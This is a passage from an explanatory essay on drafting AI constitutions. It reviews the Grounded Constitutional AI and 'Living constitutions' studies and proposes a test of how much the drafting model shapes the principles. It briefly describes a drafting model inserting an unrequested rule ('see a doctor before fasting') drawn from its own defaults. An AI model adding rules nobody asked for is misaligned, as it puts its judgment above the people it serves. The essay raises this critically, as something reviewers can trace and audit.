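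This remedy replaces the models' shared skew with the outlook of whoever writes the criteria. That is an improvement if the writers are the people the rules affect, but may not be if they are a few of the developer's employees. The criteria also have to be specific. A criterion like "be considerate of religion" is another broad principle, and the drafting model will fill in the details.

### Building principles from people's reasons

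*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) introduces Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), a way to use input from many more people. GCAI extends Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) by giving the model people's own reasons for their choices.

In one of their examples, a user wrote, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses politely asked what this meant. Annotators preferred the longer one because the other seemed "a little snarky", particularly in asking the user to rephrase "in English". A model might instead infer that people like detail.

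GCAI draws its principles from annotators' reasons and from PRISM survey statements about how AI should behave. GPT-4.1 mini turned the reasons into candidate principles, and GPT-4.1 did the same with the statements. Software grouped similar candidates, and GPT-4.1 summarized the most typical ones in each group. The final constitution had ten principles, five from each source.

Bell and colleagues showed 51 people the GCAI constitution and one made with ICAI. For personal use, 41 preferred the GCAI constitution and 10 preferred the other. For governing AI across the United States, the split was 40 to 10, with one tie. But when another 50 people rated principles one at a time, they showed no clear preference for either constitution's principles, though they rated the ICAI ones as fairer. Bell and colleagues conclude that people value how a constitution's principles work together.

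A simpler explanation for GCAI's advantage is that its principles cover harm and bias, while the ICAI principles do not. All ten ICAI principles are about clear, detailed and helpful answers, so each one is hard to object to. Since the ICAI constitution used no survey data, GCAI's advantage may come from its survey statements and not from annotators' reasons. A version of GCAI built only from those reasons would have separated the two effects.

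The difference did affect the models' behavior. Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers coded the answers themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the GCAI model's responses and 37% of the ICAI model's.

None of this measures the drafting model's influence. Bell and colleagues used only OpenAI models to write the principles, and they acknowledge that GCAI is subject to the biases of whichever model it uses. Summarizing the most typical candidates in a group can also lose an unusual point. For example, a believer's remark about religious exemptions would be unlikely to reach a list of ten. The *W* and *B* test would suit GCAI well. Researchers would have several models each turn the same reasons into principles many times, then check whether *B* − *W* is smaller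 than when the models see only people's choices.

### Recording sources and disagreement

The last remedy leaves the drafting as it is and makes its results easier to question. In *Living constitutions* (2026), Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues propose that every provision of an AI constitution should have a recorded source that justifies it, and one of three labels:

- *Settled* means that deliberation produced a text without serious objection.
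- *Contested* means that people still disagree after informed discussion. The disagreement must be about values, not facts, and must belong to a group and not just to individuals. The constitution then prints a main version and one or more minority versions with equal standing.
- *Underdetermined* means that the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open until someone applies it.

In the fasting rulebook, a reviewer could see that "leave the decision to the person" comes from the principle, while "see a doctor before fasting" has no source except the drafting model. The second rule might still be a good one, but someone would have to defend it. Someone should also check any sources the drafting model fills in, because it could easily supply a plausible justification for a rule that came from its defaults. A drawback of the underdetermined label is that it leaves the decision to the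 applying model and its defaults.

Beltoft and colleagues tested the process only in a simulation, with 1,000 citizens who proposed and challenged provisions and a committee of 50 who voted on them. The constitution remained mostly free of harmful provisions until more than 55% of citizens tried to insert them. That figure depends on the assumption that developers held half of the committee's seats and all acted in good faith. The simulation had no drafting model, so it can't show whether the labels reduce a model's influence.

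It does show that review takes a lot of work. The committee could handle 20 items per round, and even when every citizen was honest, 465 items were still waiting at the end and 23% of the harmless proposals had not entered the constitution. Beltoft and colleagues also warn that too many contested provisions could make a constitution unclear. An organization with few reviewers could use the audit to choose which rules to review first, starting with those that decide cases where *B* is high or where the models' drafts differ from what people wanted. Where *W* is high, one model keeps interpreting the same principle in different ways, so the better repair is probably to add a sentence to the principle itself.
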